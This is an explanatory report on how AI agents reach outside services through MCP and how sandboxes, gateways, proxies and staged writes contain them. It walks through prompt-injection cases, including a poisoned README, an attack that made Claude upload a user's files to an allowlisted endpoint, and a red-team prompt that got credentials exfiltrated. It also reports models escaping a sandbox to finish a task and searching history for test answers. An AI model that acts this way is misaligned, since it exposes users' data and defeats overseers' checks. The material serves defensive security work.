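# Sandboxing and wrapping AI agents' connections to outside services, starting with the low-risk ones

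## How an agent's request reaches an outside service

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop until the agent finishes its task. In each round, the model chooses a step, and the program carries it out and feeds the result back. Many useful steps involve services that other companies run, such as the code host GitHub, file storage or email. A connector is an integration that lets an agent read from or act on such a service, usually with a user's or organisation's credentials.

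Companies that deploy agents tend to add connectors in stages, starting with the ones they consider low-risk. A connector is low-consequence if its worst plausible misuse is small, visible and easy to undo. Many companies also put a wrapper between the agent and the service, meaning code that receives each request first and can pass, change, hold or refuse it. However, "low-risk" may describe only one way of using a connector rather than the whole connector. Opening an issue on GitHub is a good test case because few write operations look more harmless.

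### One request, from the model to GitHub and back

Suppose a user types "open an issue in this repository about the broken login button". A GitHub repository holds a project's code and its history, and an issue is an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks. The model can only produce text, so it cannot reach GitHub by itself. The program around it has to turn some of that text into actions.

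The common format for these requests is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in late 2024. The MCP project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Its *Architecture overview* describes three pieces of software. The host is the AI application, such as a coding assistant. The server is a program that offers tools, such as tools for GitHub. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host that uses four servers runs four clients.

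Before any of this is useful, the host has to know what the server offers. Its client sends a `tools/list` message, and the server returns an entry for each tool with a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. The host gives this list to the model along with the conversation. When the user makes the request, the model produces a structured piece of output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host parses the output and picks the right client, which sends a `tools/call` message to the server. If the server runs on another machine, the message travels over HTTP, the ordinary protocol of the web. Leaving out some metadata, and with an invented repository, it looks like this:

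```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_issue
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_issue",
            "arguments": {"owner": "acme", "repo": "website",
                          "title": "Login button does nothing",
                          "body": "Clicking it has no effect."}}}
```

A server on the same machine can receive the same JSON through the standard input of its process, with no network involved.

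GitHub is not involved until the MCP server translates the call into a request to GitHub's programming interface. This request is a second HTTP POST, sent to the path for that repository's issues, with the title and text in the body and an access token, which serves as the credential, in a header. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the MCP server holds the credentials and the service behind it accepts or rejects each request based only on the server's identity. GitHub receives no information about the agent or why it made the call. Some newer designs add the token outside the agent's sandbox, a technique called credential injection. GitHub checks that the token permits the action, creates the issue and returns its number and link. The server packs the reply as text, the client passes it to the host, and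 the host appends it to the conversation, where the model reads it and chooses its next step.

An agent can also reach an outside service without MCP. A coding agent with command-line access can run GitHub's own command-line program or write a short script that calls GitHub directly, and neither method produces an MCP message to inspect.

### What can go wrong on the way

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* traces harm to users, the model itself and outside attackers. All three could cause harm in the issue example. A user might ask the agent, carelessly or maliciously, to attach a log file that contains customers' passwords. The model might confuse two repositories with similar names, or do more than anyone asked. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers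 expect more capable models to make fewer plain mistakes but find more unexpected ways around restrictions.

Outside attackers mostly rely on prompt injection, which is text in the agent's input that gets it to follow instructions its operator did not intend. It works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. Attackers can therefore exploit the last step of the path above. If the agent reads the existing issues before it opens a new one, a stranger's issue can contain an instruction to copy a private file into the new entry. Anthropic gives the similar case of a poisoned README, the introductory file of a repository. A GitHub connector can load that file into the model's context even if the connector has passed every malware check, because those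 checks examine the connector's code and not the data that comes through it.

Models have become much better at resisting this. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time after a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. These are a vendor's figures for its own model. Even if they are accurate, an occasional attack would still succeed against an agent that many strangers can write to.

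The engineers therefore treat the likelihood of a failure separately from its blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Better training lowers the likelihood, but the blast radius grows as companies give agents more access. A token that can write to every repository in an organisation has a larger blast radius than one that can only open issues in a single repository, even though the `create_issue` message is the same with either token.

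### Four places for a wrapper

A wrapper can sit inside the agent program, at the tool-call protocol, at the network edge, or in a separate process that performs writes later.

Code inside the agent program has the most context, including the tool name, the arguments and the whole conversation that led to the call, so it can at least try to check whether the user wanted this issue. Many products also ask a person for approval at this point. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up, which makes this check less reliable. Checks in the agent program also cover only calls that go through the program's own tool-handling code, so a script that the agent has written and started can bypass them by opening its own connection.

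At the tool-call protocol, the wrapper is a gateway that carries all of the agent's MCP traffic. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway that intercepts every tool call and response. A gateway can read the tool name, the full arguments and the returned text, so it can block an attempt to open an issue in the wrong repository or scan a result for injected instructions. It normally cannot see the agent's conversation. It also cannot see traffic that does not use MCP, or what the server does after accepting a call.

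Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that a gateway used to have to parse a message's JSON body to learn which operation a request called for. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) release of 28 July 2026 made the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers compulsory for MCP over HTTP, so a gateway can now allow or refuse a tool by reading those two headers. They identify the tool, such as `create_issue`, but omit details such as the repository and the issue's text. Under *Streamable HTTP*, the specification for MCP over the web, a server's developer can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers if they are simple values, such as a name or a whole number.

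Copying also creates a risk, because a request could name a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body. The gateway would then approve the first tool while the server ran the second. The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers do not match it. It also advises gateways that enforce policy on these headers to refuse requests under older versions of the protocol, which lack this guarantee. Because the server does the comparison, an operator who does not trust the server should probably have the gateway read the body anyway.

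An egress proxy sits at the network edge and handles all traffic leaving the sandbox, including traffic from the agent's own scripts. It covers more traffic than a gateway but has less information about what each request does. Because HTTPS encrypts the request, a simple proxy can identify the destination host but little else. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can also read the method, path and body. For a direct call to GitHub, that is enough to recognise a request to create an issue, provided someone has configured the proxy to interpret GitHub's interface. If the agent uses a remote MCP server, the proxy handles only the message to that server. The request that carries the token to GitHub starts on another company's machine and doesn't pass through the proxy.

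The remaining option is a staged write, in which the agent only records the issue it wants to open, and a separate process with its own credential checks the record and sends it later. That process has the complete title and text and can wait for a person to review them, but the agent has to continue without the issue's number. Staged writes don't cover reads, which can also leak data. An agent that fetches a page from an attacker's server can put stolen text in the URL it requests.

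### Why a sandbox is not enough, and neither is a wrapper

A sandbox is an isolated place to run an agent's code, with limits on the files, programs and network it can reach. A wrapper limits what the agent can request from outside services over the connections that remain open. People often use the two words loosely, but the difference matters most when data gets out even though one of the two is working perfectly.

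Anthropic describes such a case in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which ran code in a virtual machine. An egress proxy let traffic out only to a list of approved hosts, called an allowlist. The list included Anthropic's own interface, since the product cannot work without it. An attacker's file in the user's working folder contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist. The attack did not break the virtual machine's isolation. The fix was a wrapper in the stricter sense, a second proxy that reads requests to Anthropic's interface and passes only those that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

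An internal exercise in February 2026 showed the opposite gap. A researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials from a file and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general. None of the steps needs a connector, so a gateway for MCP calls could have had nothing to check. The model's own defences could do little either, because they check for departures from what the user wants, and the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

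Connectors can also run outside a sandbox by design. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to communicate with databases and other processes on the user's computer. It now treats them like any other software the user installs. The virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs.

### When a wrapper can be trusted

Anderson (1972) set out the conditions for a checkpoint of this kind in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs, whereas earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders out. An agent that has taken in an attacker's instructions is in a similar position to that user. The panel proposed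 a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how this failed on a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system handled input and output on the user's behalf with that check switched off. Using the whole operating system as the checkpoint did not help either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions and nobody could test it completely. An MCP server is in a similar position today, since it acts on the agent's behalf with its own credential, often outside the sandbox's checks.

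The tamper-proofing requirement is hardest to meet for wrappers inside the agent program. Son (2026) argues in *Governed MCP* that a check running as a library in the agent's own process is no real barrier, because other code in that process can skip or overwrite it. This is right for agents that run the code they generate in the same process, but the argument is much weaker if the program only parses the model's output and runs generated code elsewhere. Anthropic's repair to Cowork compromises on tamper-proofing. The new proxy sits inside the virtual machine, closer to the agent's code than an outside proxy would be, because it can distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers only from there.

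A check that is "always invoked" must also cover startup. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a downloaded repository contained a settings file with a command to run automatically. Claude Code read the file while starting up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code read such files only after the user has answered.

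It is harder to assess whether a wrapper meets Anderson's condition of being small enough to test completely. In Anthropic's experience, the standard components held up and its own allowlist proxy failed, yet hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, are not small. Years of attacks by other people seem to have provided some of the assurance that Anderson wanted from complete testing. A wrapper that relies on a language model to judge requests cannot meet the condition as he wrote it. Anthropic's classifier for approving commands in Claude Code misses about 17% of overeager actions, and the company presents it as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

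Anderson also listed the assumptions behind a reference monitor, including that the system has positively identified every user at all times. MCP servers often don't meet this assumption. Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 of them and found that 2,846, or 46.4%, had authorization that was missing, cached or reused across calls, so one caller could act on permission granted to another. The figure describes how the servers behave, not how exposed they are, and a server that only one program on a laptop can reach is in much less danger than one open to the internet. The researchers separately examined 87 popular projects and found that eight had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

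The Cowork leak happened because an allowlist entry was too broad, even though the proxy ran every time, nobody had tampered with it, and it applied the list correctly. Anthropic now regards permitting a domain as granting every function an agent can reach through it. An entry that permits GitHub has the same defect, and so does a narrower one that permits `create_issue`, because it allows both filing a bug report in a private repository and pasting a private file into an issue in a public one. To tell these apart, a wrapper needs to know which repository the issue is for, who can read it, and something about the text.

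## File export and the first plugins, 2023 to 2024

The first mass-market products that let a model use tools limited what each tool could do, which made many harmful requests impossible. They did little checking of individual requests. OpenAI's launch post *ChatGPT plugins* (23 March 2023) introduced a web browser, a Python interpreter called Code Interpreter, and plugins from outside companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack.

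### Separate limits for browsing, code and plugins

The browser could send only GET requests, the kind that fetch a page, so it could read a hotel's website but not submit the booking form. OpenAI said this reduced some risks without eliminating them. A GET request can still leak text by including it in the URL.

Code Interpreter ran the model's Python code in a sandbox with temporary disk space. A session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so new code could build on earlier results. Network controls blocked the code from accessing the internet. OpenAI admitted that this made the sandbox less useful but considered it the right initial trade-off.

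Only the third-party plugins could act on outside services. A plugin's developer published a specification of its operations and a manifest, a short file with one description for people and another for the model. The user chose which plugins to enable. ChatGPT then added their descriptions to the conversation, much as a host today adds the tool list from an MCP server. The model decided when to call a plugin.

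ChatGPT could therefore run arbitrary code only without network access, and its networked tools could perform only operations that a developer had declared. *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023), published on 1 August 2023, announced a plugin that undid this division by giving ChatGPT a cloud computer with a terminal, a file system and internet access. The computer ran in a sandbox on the servers of E2B, the company behind the plugin, so it probably put OpenAI's own systems at no extra risk. But a user who enabled the plugin let the model run any command on a networked machine and send that machine any data from the conversation, even though Code Interpreter's own limits had not changed.

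Before launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI cited these findings when it decided to widen access gradually.

### Who got access, and when

Access began with a waitlist. On 12 May 2023, OpenAI began rolling out browsing and third-party plugins to all subscribers to the paid Plus plan (*ChatGPT release notes*). *ChatGPT Plus Users Gear up for Unprecedented Access to 70+ Plug-Ins* (Torres, 2023) reported more than 70 plugins at that point. Users installed each one themselves and could enable at most three in a session, according to an MIT Sloan guide, which also warned that OpenAI did not directly verify the outside services.

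Code Interpreter followed on 6 July. The tool with no internet access was thus the last to reach most subscribers, which is the wrong way round if the aim was to release the least consequential tool first. OpenAI seems to have staged the audience for each tool more than it ranked the tools against each other. (The ranking of connectors by risk came later.)

OpenAI switched browsing off on 3 July because the browser could reproduce a page's full text when a user asked for it, and restored it in late September. Limiting the browser to GET requests prevents it from submitting a form but doesn't restrict what it shows the user.

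OpenAI stopped new conversations with third-party plugins on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. The reasons look commercial. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said plugins lacked product-market fit, and by then OpenAI was promoting custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs.

### A file export, step by step

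Code Interpreter's way of handling files has lasted much better. Suppose a user wants a chart made from a sales spreadsheet.

1. The user uploads the spreadsheet, up to about 100 MB in the 2023 version as the newsletter Latent Space described it. The container receives a copy, and the original stays where it was.
2. The model writes a script, which runs inside the container.
3. The script saves a new file to the container's temporary disk.
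4. ChatGPT offers the file, and the user downloads it.
5. The user opens the file, and may then send it to someone or save it over the original.

Nothing outside the container changes before the download. If a bad script ruins the copy, the user can upload the spreadsheet again. The agent holds no credential for an outside service. The user can also judge a finished file, which is easier for most people than judging a command before it runs. Until the download, file export fits the definition of low-consequence very well, although it is barely a connector because no outside service takes part.

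"Export" has since come to mean more than giving the user a file. In October 2026 OpenAI added a slide editor to ChatGPT that exports to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides. The first two produce files, but Google Slides is an online service, so exporting to it presumably writes to the user's Google account, under whatever sharing settings apply there. A company that has approved "file export" as low-risk may have approved both kinds of export. Input had already changed in May 2024, when users became able to bring files in directly from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. This made the input step a connector that reads private documents.

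### What can still go wrong with a file

The sandbox's protection ends when the file leaves it. Office documents can contain macros and web pages can contain scripts, and both may run on the user's computer with the user's access. Even a plain table has some risk, because a spreadsheet program may treat a cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula. An attacker could plant such content in a document that the agent converts, or use prompt injection to have the agent add it. A wrapper at the download step could refuse files with macros or convert everything to plain text. But converting to plain text would remove working formulas, which were often the reason users asked for a spreadsheet.

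Private data is harder to catch. Suppose the agent summarises a payroll by department and leaves the individual salaries on a hidden sheet. The download harms nobody, since the user already had the salaries. But if the user then emails the file to a supplier, the supplier receives the salaries too, and no wrapper around the agent covers that email.

Files that belong to different tasks can also get mixed up inside the container. Incoherency's *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* describes a note in the container which said that the system had been allocated just for the user. That separates users from each other, but not the GPTs that one user talks to, many of which are built by strangers. The security blog Embrace The Red reported in 2024 that a user's GPTs all shared one Code Interpreter space, so a malicious GPT could read or overwrite files from the user's other conversations, including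 those with ChatGPT itself. Files that a builder had attached to a private GPT were exposed too, because ChatGPT copied them into the shared space as soon as that GPT ran code.

### When the agent works in a real folder

Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, still follows the older pattern. It runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session and no access to the user's computer. Anthropic describes the blast radius as minimal and says the design also limits what Claude can do.

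Claude Cowork, the desktop agent, drops the download step. The user picks a folder, and Cowork mounts it, making the real folder visible inside the agent's virtual machine. A mistake by the agent now changes the user's own files. Anthropic accepts possible damage inside the folder and tries to make sure that the agent can reach nothing else until the user adds connectors.

Cowork offers three mount modes. In read-only mode, the agent can use the files but has to put its results elsewhere, which restores most of the safety of the upload step. Read-write mode lets it change and delete the files. The third mode allows writing but blocks deletion. This should prevent the accident people fear most, in which an agent deletes everything in a folder while tidying it. Judging by its name, however, this mode still lets the agent overwrite a file, and the original contents would be lost unless a backup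 exists.

None of the modes limits reading, so a read-only mount would not have prevented the Cowork leak.

A mount also depends on checking correctly where each path leads. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location. If the folder `work` contains a link called `notes` that points to the user's private keys, the path `work/notes` appears to be inside the folder. A program that validates the path before following the link will approve the request and then open the keys. Anthropic's engineers therefore advise resolving all links first and then validating the real destination. Administrators at business customers can also set a list of folders that users may mount.

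### The ChatGPT container in January 2026

OpenAI still blocked code in the sandbox from sending requests to the internet, but added a few limited ways to bring in outside content. Willison explored the container on 26 January 2026, when OpenAI had not documented most of the changes, and found that the model could now run shell commands and code in about a dozen languages (*ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, 2026).

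The container got software packages through a proxy that OpenAI ran. Settings inside the container pointed the standard installers, pip for Python and npm for JavaScript, to this proxy instead of the public package sites. A separate tool, `container.download`, downloaded a file from a web address into the container.

To see whether this tool could leak data, Willison tried to get ChatGPT to build an address with extra text in it, but the tool rejected the address because it had not appeared earlier in the conversation. According to the error message, the model first had to open the address with the browsing tool, `web.run`. That tool accepted a short constructed query, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained earlier prompts. Willison thought the design was safe but wondered whether it would withstand a determined security researcher. He made only a few attempts and relied on the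 model's description of its own tools for some details, so his tests are better evidence of how the design works than of how well it resists attack.

The same list of tools included read-only access to Gmail, Google Calendar and contacts. A conversation could therefore include both private email and a tool that fetches from the web, so the check on web addresses mattered more than when users supplied every file themselves.

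### The "consequential" flag

The GPTs that OpenAI introduced in November 2023 could call outside services through "actions". To add an action, a GPT's builder supplied a description of the service's interface in OpenAPI, a standard format for such descriptions. Actions came with an early wrapper inside the agent program that determined when ChatGPT had to ask the user before making a call.

OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describe a line called `x-openai-isConsequential`, which controls how ChatGPT asks users to confirm an action. If the builder sets it to `true`, ChatGPT must ask every time. If the builder sets it to `false`, ChatGPT still asks but also shows an "always allow" button, which lets the user skip later confirmations. If the line is missing, ChatGPT treats GET operations as `false` and all others as `true`. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and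 paying for a hotel room.

An invented interface for a list of issues shows who is in control:

```yaml
paths:
  /issues:
    get:
      operationId: listIssues
    post:
      operationId: createIssue
      x-openai-isConsequential: false
```

By default, ChatGPT would ask the user before creating each new issue. The last line lets the user turn that question off permanently. A developer in the forum thread *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT* tried this on a POST request and reported happily that it worked. Builders, who have an obvious interest in fewer interruptions, decide whether their own operations are consequential. Microsoft, which supports the same line in Microsoft 365 Copilot, advises developers to mark any action with side effects as `true`, but still leaves that decision to them.

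The flag is also too coarse. Like an allowlist entry for `create_issue`, it covers the whole operation, whatever the repository or the text. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may send parts of a conversation to an action's endpoint, and a GET request can carry them, even though the default for GET treats reading as harmless. When the flag triggers a confirmation prompt, its value depends on whether users still read the prompts after seeing many.

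The flag still works, but it will soon stop working in ChatGPT. A post of 18 August 2026 in the forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026) quotes OpenAI's help pages as saying that personal accounts can no longer create GPTs. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for existing GPTs, and 11 February 2027 for some government-certified workspaces and customers with an approved delay. OpenAI is moving creators to a new product, again called plugins, which combines instructions, reference files and connected apps. Custom actions do not transfer automatically, so builders have to set up and test replacements, and should review then which operations need a person's approval.

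### Simulated tools and an undo button

Two research groups proposed alternatives to asking the user each time. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2023) introduced ToolEmu, a system for finding dangerous behaviour before an agent touched a real service. A second language model simulated the tools, so testers could include tools that nobody had built. When the agent asked to transfer money or delete a file, this model generated a plausible reply, and another model judged whether the agent had done something risky.

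The ToolEmu benchmark had 36 toolkits and 144 test cases. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automatic judge. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could really happen, so nearly a third were doubtful. The rates also describe models from 2023. A more lasting weakness is that a simulated service cannot reveal a mistake in the real one's permissions. In a related practice, Anthropic advises companies to run unreviewed remote tools on fake data first, which tests the real tool without risking real records.

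In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from the view that people judge results better than they judge proposed code. They designed a runtime, a program that carries out an agent's actions, that lets the agent act first and the user review the outcome afterwards. To make this tolerable, they included an undo feature and, for when undo was impossible, damage confinement, which limits what the agent can reach.

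For calls to web services, GoEx kept a table that paired actions with their reverses. If an action had no entry, the language model proposed one, and GoEx recorded whether it worked. The researchers accepted that the model could be wrong once for each new action. Developers who needed a guarantee could fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it. For databases, GoEx could hold a transaction open until the user approved it. This made undo reliable, but it reduced performance and could keep other users waiting.

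GoEx's damage confinement was much cruder. It searched the user's request for a service's name and supplied only that service's credentials, so a request to send a Slack message would not give access to the user's bank account. It stored the credentials on the user's device, but in the Slack example it put the real secret in the container where the model's code ran. That code could presumably read the secret, an exposure that credential injection later removed.

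The paper doesn't measure how often generated undo actions succeed, and Patil and colleagues concede that some work, such as an audit, needs checks on the process as well as the result. A larger objection is that undo can restore a system's state but can't make exposed information secret again. Their example of undo is deleting a sent Slack message, but someone may have read it by then. Reviewing outcomes doesn't help much against theft either because, as Anthropic's engineers point out, the log after a successful injection shows only an authorised call that worked.

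Later designs still confine agents but put more weight on getting permission before they act. *Agentao* (2026), a proposal for an agent runtime, calls for permission modes, user consent and a refusal to act when authority is unclear. It also asks for records good enough to reconstruct what happened, a more modest aim than reversing it. GoEx suggested that services offer a "dry run", a preview of a change before it takes effect, which is similar to the staged writes that companies adopted later.

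Undo worked best for files. GoEx confined the agent to a folder tracked by Git, a version-control system, and restored an earlier version if the user rejected the result. To test an undo action that the model had generated, GoEx could mount the folder read-only, copy its contents into a container, run the action and its reverse on the copy, and compare the copy with the original. Git could not track anything outside the folder, and large folders took up a lot of space. Within those limits, the user did not have to trust the model to reverse a change correctly, because Git kept the old version.

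## Why code hosting came early among connectors, 2024 to mid-2025

GitHub is built on Git, the version-control system that GoEx used to undo an agent's changes to files. Code hosting is an attractive early connector because Git keeps the old version after a mistaken change, and programmers are used to checking each other's changes before accepting them. However, the public record doesn't show that companies connected code hosting first, or that low risk was their main reason for connecting it early.

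### The order in which connectors appeared

Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol*, the November 2024 post that launched MCP, announced ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git, the Postgres database and Puppeteer, which controls a web browser. Anthropic therefore released the GitHub server at the same time as servers for file storage, messaging and a database.

These servers differed in what they could do. According to Model Context Protocol's *Google Drive server*, the Drive server could only search and read files, and it asked Google for read-only access. The Postgres server was also read-only. VIPS, a college that publishes guides to MCP servers, explains that it ran each query in a read-only transaction, so the database rejected any attempt to insert, change or delete records. VIPS also recommends connecting through a database account that can only read. This is a firmer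 limit, because a query that ended the transaction early would still lack permission to write.

Of these three connectors, only the GitHub server could change anything. Its documentation, republished on npm as *GitHub MCP Server*, lists a tool that creates or updates a file in a repository. This difference fits the idea that developers were comfortable with writes to GitHub earlier than with writes to a database, but it is weak evidence. According to the archive notice reproduced in Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search*, the MCP project's developers built these example servers to demonstrate the protocol and gave no security guarantees, so they may simply have chosen the tools that made a good demonstration.

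ChatGPT users could import files from Google Drive and OneDrive starting in May 2024, a year before the GitHub connector, but they picked each file themselves. OpenAI then added connectors in quick succession, first in deep research, a mode that searches many sources and writes a report with citations.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 8 May | GitHub in deep research |
| 12 May | SharePoint and OneDrive in deep research |
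| 15 May | Dropbox in deep research |
| 4 June | A list of eleven services for deep research, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar and Teams; custom connectors through MCP |
| 24 June | Dropbox, Box, Google Drive, OneDrive and SharePoint in ordinary chat, for the Pro plan |
| 11 and 12 August | GitHub, then Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts, in ordinary chat for the Pro plan |
| 29 September | Instant Checkout, for buying from Etsy sellers in the United States |
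| 13 October | Slack, for bringing channels and direct messages into ChatGPT |

The connectors do not seem to have been released in order of risk. GitHub was first in deep research, but only by four days. Gmail, which holds far more sensitive material for most people, followed in less than a month. In ordinary chat, the file stores came first and GitHub arrived seven weeks later. Support for shopping also came two weeks before support for reading Slack messages.

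The order in which operations were allowed, with reading before writing, is more consistent than the order in which services were added. Almost everything in the table was read-only. The exception is Instant Checkout, where the user had to confirm each purchase explicitly and paid the merchant directly. OpenAI's *Connecting GitHub to ChatGPT* explains that the GitHub app can analyse and search code but not push changes, and directs users who want to push code to Codex, the company's coding agent. Slack followed the same pattern more slowly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026) announced on 19 June 2026, eight months after the first Slack connector, that business and education customers could let ChatGPT join channels, create reminders, upload files and update a user's profile. Administrators choose which of these actions to allow.

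There were also commercial reasons to connect GitHub early. Engadget's *ChatGPT Deep Research can now connect to GitHub* pointed out that programmers were a notable audience for AI assistants, and that Microsoft owned GitHub and had invested heavily in OpenAI. None of the announcements listed here gives low risk as the reason for the order of the connectors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings deep research to Github*, an OpenAI product manager said at the GitHub connector's launch that the goal was to fit ChatGPT better into companies' internal work.

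### The case for code hosting

Even if risk did not decide the order, there is a good argument that code hosting deserved its early place. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to fix a broken login button.

1. The agent creates a branch, a separate line of work within the repository. The main branch, from which the company builds its website, stays as it was.
2. The agent edits a file on the new branch and saves the edit as a commit. Git keeps both the old and the new version.
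3. The agent opens a pull request, which proposes merging the branch into the main one.
4. The project's automated tests run on the proposed code and report any failures.
5. A colleague reads the diff, a display of the lines added and removed, and either merges the change or closes the request.

A bad repair that reaches step 5 takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer misses the problem and merges the repair, someone can restore the old code with a new commit. GitHub describes much the same procedure in a guide to its MCP server, where the agent opens the pull request and then asks for reviewers. Software teams had long needed protection against each other's mistakes, so GitHub did not have to invent any of this for agents.

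Credentials can also be narrow. When OpenAI launched its connector, users authorised it on GitHub and then selected the repositories it could access, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches GitHub "connector" for ChatGPT Deep Research*. OpenAI's *Set up the GitHub Enterprise app template in ChatGPT* describes narrower permissions within a repository. Read-only questions about code need permission to read the repository's metadata and contents. Administrators can add read access to issues, pull requests or the results of automated jobs if needed, and can grant write access to each separately. An administrator could therefore let an agent comment on issues without letting it change code.

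The most underrated reason code hosting came early may be that its users can judge the result. Claude Code launched with a simple rule that allowed reading and required approval for writes, commands and network access. Anthropic considers this workable only because the average user is a developer who can read a command and knows what it would delete. It did not expect the same of office workers using Cowork. Pull requests also go to developers, who can review them in their own time instead of approving one command after another.

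All of this depends on how the company has set up its repository. VIPS warns that the GitHub server can push straight to the main branch, or merge a pull request, if its token has write access. The company has to turn on branch protection, a setting that makes GitHub refuse such changes until they meet conditions such as a review. The early GitHub server automatically created a branch if a call specified one that did not exist. This convenience would not have stopped a call that specified the main branch.

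Git's history is less helpful with secrets. If an agent commits a password and removes it in the next commit, anyone with access to the repository can still find it in the old version, so the company has to replace the password. Git's history doesn't include comments or issues.

Automated tests also create a risk, because the tests in step 4 run the agent's code before the reviewer in step 5 has looked at it. How much damage that code can do depends on what the test machine can reach. It can do little on a machine with no secrets and no network access, but some companies run tests on the same machines they use to publish software.

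### How email, payments and databases compare

Assessing other services on the same properties gives quite different results. The table compares a pull request with three operations that companies usually treat more cautiously. It describes typical arrangements, which a particular company may have improved.

| Property | Pull request | Sending email | Making a payment | Writing to a production database |
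|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a mistake | Close it, or restore the old code | Not possible once someone has read it | A refund, if the recipient cooperates | Restore a backup, perhaps losing later changes |
| Place to prepare the change | A branch | A draft | An unpaid basket | A test copy, if one exists |
| Usual check by a person | A colleague reviews it | Often none besides the sender | The payer confirms it | Varies widely |
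| Narrow credential | One repository, selected operations | Often the whole mailbox | A card with a spending cap | Selected tables, reading only |
| Automated checks | The project's tests | Filters for spam and leaks | Fraud checks | Rules about valid values |
| Who can judge the result | Developers | Most users | Most users | Specialists |

Sending email does badly mainly because of the first row. Most people can judge whether an email is right, though they couldn't judge a diff, but this only helps if they read the email before it goes out. Afterwards, the recipient can forward it to anyone. Reading email often uses the same connector. It sends nothing, but it exposes the agent to text from any stranger who has the user's address.

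Payments are in some ways safer than their reputation suggests. The amount is known in advance, the transaction appears on a statement, and a spending cap puts a firm limit on the loss, while the harm from an email has no comparable limit. Payments are still a poor starting point for an agent acting alone, because a fraudster who receives the money will not cooperate with a refund. OpenAI's early move into shopping is easier to understand given that the model could find the product but the user confirmed the purchase.

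A production database, the live one that a company's services depend on, is harder to repair than a repository, even with good backups, because other programs act on its data immediately. If an agent changes a thousand delivery addresses, the warehouse may ship the parcels before anyone notices, and restoring last night's backup would also erase today's orders. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to production.

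### Ranking operations instead of services

These comparisons suggest five things to look at when ranking an operation:

- **Severity** is the damage that one bad call could do.
- **Reversibility** is whether someone can restore the earlier state, and at what cost.
- **Visibility** is how soon someone who would object is likely to notice.
- **Reach beyond the organisation** is whether outsiders can see the result or suffer from it.
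- **Breadth of permission** is what else the same credential allows.

Adding up scores for the five factors would be misleading, because they depend on each other. Visibility helps when someone can still act on what they see. A sender may spot a mistaken email within seconds and be unable to do anything about it. Reversibility helps little if nobody notices the change for six months. Severity should probably come first, because the other four hardly matter when the worst outcome is trivial. Breadth applies to the credential rather than the call, and it matters most when something other than the intended call happens.

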